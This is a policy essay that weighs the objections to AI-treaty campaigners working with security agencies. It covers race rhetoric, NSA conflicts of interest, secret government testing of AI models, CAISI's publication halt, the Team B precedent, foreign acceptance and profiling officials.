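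Supporters can answer that deterrence does not require perfect intelligence. A leader may hold back because sabotage is likely enough, and a company with thousands of employees, phones and computers gives foreign spies many ways to gain access. This argument is reasonable while companies build the most advanced AI in large, well-known data centres. It is much weaker for a small secret project, and the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to start one.

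In the worked example, an agency that acted on any single source would be wrong about 97% of the time. Each mistake would lead to a wasted inspection under a treaty, while under a policy of sabotage it could lead to an attack on an innocent factory in a country with nuclear weapons. The draft treaty also allows sabotage and military strikes, but only as a last resort, after governments have had a chance to ask questions and inspect the building.

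## Arguments about the costs of security agencies' support

Critics of the security route fear that campaigners who tell officials that AI threatens national survival encourage them to plan the sabotage of Chinese data centres instead of treating superintelligence as a danger that China shares. They also object that the agencies use the technology a treaty would limit, work in secret, sometimes slant their estimates and alarm other countries. Some of these objections are strong, but several would apply to any AI treaty, whoever campaigned for it.

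### Turning a shared danger into a race

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how an issue becomes a security matter, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation. If the audience agrees, leaders can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that voters and courts would normally resist. The three generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where opponents can object and bargain.

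Critics can use this theory to argue against the campaigners. Campaigners present superintelligence as a threat to survival because governments act faster on such threats. But security agencies protect one country from others, so they look for an enemy behind every threat. An official who hears that AI could kill everyone will therefore tell the president that China must not build it first. The campaigners will have won the president's attention, but he will respond by speeding up AI development.

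The weak step in this argument is the claim that officials always look for an enemy. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, treated AI systems that might escape human control as a separate problem from hostile states. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", although each still regarded the other's country as his main opponent. Buzan and Wæver later used the term "macrosecuritisation" for leaders' attempts to protect something larger than their own state. Such attempts often fail. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers responded to nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity, and found that rivalry often led them to put national security first.

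Campaigners can lower the risk by choosing warnings that a Chinese official could also give in Beijing, such as "Nobody knows how to control such a system" rather than "America must not fall behind." But they can't control how a security official repeats the warning in a meeting about China.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even before anyone is racing. Believing there is a race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governments a reason to stop cooperating, so the talk can help start one. They wanted people to describe AI instead as something countries could develop together for shared benefit.

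Chinese leaders use security language too. Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that they did so partly to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence.

People who think the race is real will answer that campaigners shouldn't hide an inconvenient fact. The companies certainly compete. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind American ones. But that gap in model quality doesn't show whether Xi intends to build superintelligence.

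Anthropic left the rivalry with China out of its June 2026 warning that AI systems might soon build their own successors. It wrote that a pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, complained that the company's analysis of how to manage that prospect never used the word "China". A campaigner who copies Anthropic avoids race rhetoric but doesn't address the first question a security official will ask, which is whether China would stop too. It would be better to name China as the other country that has to stop.

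### Agencies that use what a treaty would limit

One argument is that security agencies have a conflict of interest. People give poor advice about limits on tools they depend on, and the Pentagon and the NSA increasingly depend on the most capable AI models. On this view, a president should discount their advice on a treaty that would stop companies from building better models.

The NSA is the clearest case, because it would judge the danger of models that it wants for its own attacks. Goldstein cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are dangerously good at hacking.

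The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is less clear evidence. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trump tried to blacklist it and demanded that other government contractors stop doing business with it. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might control.

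More than two dozen former defence and intelligence officials, academics and technology experts protested the designation in a letter to Congress, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. They called it an "inappropriate use of executive authority" and asked for clear rules on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. One of them was Michael Hayden, a former CIA director. He was a surprising ally for a company that wanted limits on surveillance, because he had led the NSA when it began intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants after the September 2001 attacks.

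Treaty advocates could conclude from this dispute that a department that punished a supplier over two restrictions would probably fight a treaty with many more. They could also conclude that retired security leaders will sometimes oppose a serving defence secretary in public. But the letter concerned how the military uses AI, not how powerful an AI system companies may build, so Hayden's signature is no evidence that he would support a cap on training.

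The Pentagon's position also leaves room for a treaty. Its officials wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and a ratified treaty would change what is lawful. An officer could object to a company setting limits on the armed forces and still accept limits that the president and the Senate had approved.

Some of the people who advise the Pentagon would lose money under a treaty. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology. Elon Musk, whose company builds AI models, leads it with Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. They work under Emil Michael, who also handles AI incidents for the Super Intelligence Force. Three watchdog groups sued over the project's secrecy. In November a federal judge described its activities as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according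 to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records but has not decided the case.

The best reply is that every arms treaty has faced this problem. The Joint Chiefs of 1963 commanded the forces armed with nuclear weapons, and senators wanted their opinion partly for that reason. An agency's support for a limit on its own tools is more convincing because the agency has something to lose. Senators should be more suspicious of its opposition and ask how much of it comes from fear of losing those tools.

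### What outsiders can see of the government's tests

Critics also say that the June order prevents outsiders from seeing how the government evaluates AI models. They argue that experts can correct a test only if they can see it. The NSA's benchmark and the rules for applying it are secret, so outsiders would not notice if the agency passed a dangerous model or held back a harmless one.

The government has kept almost everything secret so far. It finished its voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or reveal who took part. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework and its legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for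 AI model release* (2026). The first release ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of it, as shown by screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026).

On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They included the seven-page framework and 28 messages that told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early. Officials claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those claims.

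"No view" is a slight exaggeration, because companies may talk about the testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for testing and found the process "productive". But a developer's praise doesn't show what was tested or whether the model did well.

A columnist in Semafor's *View* defended the secrecy. He thought the government had little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. The review mainly gives officials early knowledge of what is coming, and they would want to keep private anything useful for cyberattack or defence. That is a good reason to hide test questions and newly discovered software flaws, but not the legal basis of the programme or the criteria for choosing partners.

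A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides alone which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres would run the tests, at a cost of roughly $30–75 million in the first year, but the NSA's director would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres' reports would remain classified, so the public would not see the results, but the NSA would find it harder to overlook a mistake. One of the suggested centres belongs to MITRE, the contractor the Pentagon hired to run Project Meridian, so the independent testers would need some checking too.

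Secrecy need not prevent an AI treaty, since senators read a classified estimate before they approved New START. But the treaty itself would need a test that Beijing could also check.

### Did the White House silence the Commerce Department's testers?

Critics often add that the White House ordered the government's civilian testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST, to stop publishing. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported this in June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports.

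The primary sources support only part of this. Senator Ted Budd's press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains his letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, which refers to "reports" of the instruction. In an August letter, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking CAISI's assessments, but he too cited the press. Neither letter proves that officials gave the order.

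CAISI published at least two assessments in July, so the claim that it stopped publishing in June is wrong as stated. Its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July (NIST, 2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), written with the British AI Security Institute, covers another Chinese model. But officials could have allowed these reports while blocking reports on American models.

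An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI had since stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. A rewritten version, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, dates the halt to August, when members of Congress began asking questions. Staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and critics feared that this would let politics influence the centre's work.

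Vacancies in the director's post may also explain why the centre published less. One director served for four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. The centre, which is part of NIST, has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations, but its description of that role includes no promise to publish them.

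For treaty advocates, selective publication may be worse than publishing nothing. If the American government publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones, readers will conclude that the danger comes from Chinese models. Even Budd, who wanted more openness, argued for it partly because CAISI's reports help Americans avoid unsafe Chinese models.

### Team B and slanted intelligence

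Opponents of a treaty can also use intelligence estimates against it. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts write a rival to the agency's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The president's board of intelligence advisers had pressed for this because some members thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions and is remembered as Team B. Its members included the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, and most already distrusted Soviet intentions.

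Team B saw the CIA's secret material and concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It fairly criticised CIA analysts for assuming that those leaders thought like Americans, but it also made serious mistakes. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the true number. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one in secret.

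Someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press within weeks. Nitze and Pipes also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned against SALT II. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the panel for representing only one part of expert opinion. The invasion of Afghanistan did more to stop SALT II than the panel did, but the panel gave the treaty's opponents an argument that seemed to rest on secret evidence.

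The same thing could easily happen to an AI treaty. Analysts would have to judge how close China was to superintelligence and whether it had hidden any chips. A hostile panel could conclude that most of the world's untraced AI chips were in secret Chinese data centres, and treat the lack of satellite evidence as a sign that China had hidden them well.

Supporters of a treaty can distort intelligence too. In a report that leaked in 1976, a House investigation led by Otis Pike accused Henry Kissinger of restricting the circulation of intelligence about possible Soviet violations of SALT I. A president who wanted an AI deal might similarly restrict the circulation of evidence against China.

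These arguments don't justify avoiding the agencies, because a treaty's opponents could ask for a new Team B whether or not campaigners had worked with them. But campaigners who tell senators that the agencies know best will have no answer when an agency, or a panel with access to its files, reports that the treaty is unsafe. They would do better to ask for reviewers who disagree with one another, and for a clear account of what evidence would change each reviewer's mind.

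### Would other countries accept it?

If American intelligence helped to design an AI treaty, Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that its inspections were a cover for espionage. The treaty would let inspectors into Chinese data centres, American spies hid listening equipment in the UN's monitoring system in Iraq, and the NSA reportedly uses AI in cyber operations against China.

China faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its diplomats objected that national technical means would favour countries with better satellites and more spies. Under the compromise, a government can use information gathered by these means to request an inspection if it obtained the information consistently with international law, and 30 of the 51 members of an international council must approve the request. Suspicion of American intelligence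 led China to bargain over the rules rather than abandon the talks, and it signed the treaty in 1996, though it has not ratified it.

Goldstein is more pessimistic and thinks China has shown interest in AI safeguards largely to weaken the American lead. If he is right, a treaty that slowed American companies might appeal to Beijing for that reason, although a complete halt would also leave China permanently behind.

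Diplomats or Treasury officials could lead the talks publicly while intelligence officers advised them privately, as governments have usually done in arms control. An American campaign that advertised its support from former spies would make this arrangement harder, because Chinese officials could also see publicity aimed at senators.

Smaller states have different worries, because few have satellites or agencies that could check what Washington and Beijing reported, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would give those two powers control of inspections. They have also seen that American security policy can affect them suddenly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national-security concerns that Goldstein describes as undefined.

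Many states have nevertheless joined an openly unequal treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for now and forbids them to all other parties. In return, the other parties received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. An AI treaty would probably need a similar offer, such as guaranteed access to permitted models, and a council on which smaller states had real votes.

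### Trust and power at home

Some Americans would also distrust a treaty because intelligence chiefs supported it. James Clapper, who endorsed New START as Director of National Intelligence in 2010, told the Senate in March 2013 that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Clapper apologised for his answer. Senators who remember his testimony may want a second opinion on intelligence agencies' judgments about whether China is violating the treaty.

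The larger fear is that a treaty would concentrate power. To enforce a cap on training, governments would have to track AI chips, approve large projects and watch some researchers. Security agencies would do much of this work in secret. A president could then use these powers to reward friendly companies, punish critics and keep the most capable systems for the state.

The first steps have already happened without a treaty. Protect Democracy argues in its lawsuit that the executive branch now decides, without legislation, which companies can release products and which customers get them. That probably overstates the legal power of a voluntary framework, but companies that saw what happened to Anthropic have good reason to cooperate.

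Treaty advocates answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. A company that could control it might become stronger than any government, and if nobody could control it, people would lose power altogether. This answer is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. Everyone else would want protections in the treaty's text. Judges could hear appeals from companies that lose a licence, legislators could inspect the monitoring programme, and the surveillance powers could expire unless Congress renewed them. The most important protection would be a ban on secret government training runs, because a treaty that stopped only private companies would leave the security agencies with a monopoly.

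### Is it fair to profile the people you want to persuade?

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has profiled at least 14 influential people and suggested how to persuade each of them. An objector could argue that using psychological profiles this way is manipulative, however good the cause, because they help a campaigner find appeals that will work even if the reasons are bad. Honest persuasion, on this view, gives people reasons they can judge for themselves.

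Whether the second premise is true depends on how the campaigner uses the profile. Teachers, diplomats and lobbyists adapt what they say to their listeners. A campaigner can talk to Pope Leo about human dignity and to a general about accidents without deceiving either, if both arguments are true and the campaigner would repeat each one in front of the other listener. The coalition also published its memo, so the people it profiles can read how the group hopes to persuade them.

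Guerreschi's suggestion that Trump might agree to a treaty for the wrong reasons, including vanity, is harder to defend. He could reply that voters care much more about what a president signs than about why he signs it. But a president who signed to win praise might withdraw once the praise ended, and the draft treaty would need to last for decades.

Profiling a serving security official would be unwise even if it were ethical. Intelligence officers compile similar files on the beliefs and desires of people they are trying to recruit as spies. An official who learned that a foreign non-profit had written one would probably report it, and colleagues would stop answering the group's emails. European data-protection law also restricts what an Italian organisation can do with information about people's political and philosophical beliefs, with an exception for beliefs they have clearly made public.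 A campaigner can stay within reasonable limits by sticking to speeches, votes and published articles, and leaving out families, health and private weaknesses.

### The case for talking to the agencies anyway

An advocate can accept most of these objections and still defend the strategy. The Senate is very unlikely to approve an AI treaty if the security agencies testify against it. The NSA and Clayton's task force already shape AI policy, and they will continue to do so if campaigners stay away. Officials would then hear mainly from AI companies, defence contractors and people who want to beat China, and would be less well informed about the dangers that worry treaty advocates.

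History mostly supports the claim about the Senate. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is an exception, but officers have far more use for AI than they had for those weapons. The events of 2026 are strong evidence that agencies already shape policy.

Talking to the agencies might increase their power, because an official who wants a larger budget or a new legal power can quote worried scientists in support of it. The risk depends on what campaigners ask for. In a handout, Torres asks the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to prohibit the most dangerous AI, which would give both departments more authority over private companies. Asking the agencies to estimate whether the United States could detect a secret training run would produce useful information without giving anyone a new power.

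Campaigners can also support the civilian bodies that might check the agencies' work. Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, both wanted CAISI to publish more, so a request for independent public testing could win votes from both parties. NSA officials who favoured a treaty would also have reason to welcome such testing, because some senators who distrust the NSA might believe the civilian testers.
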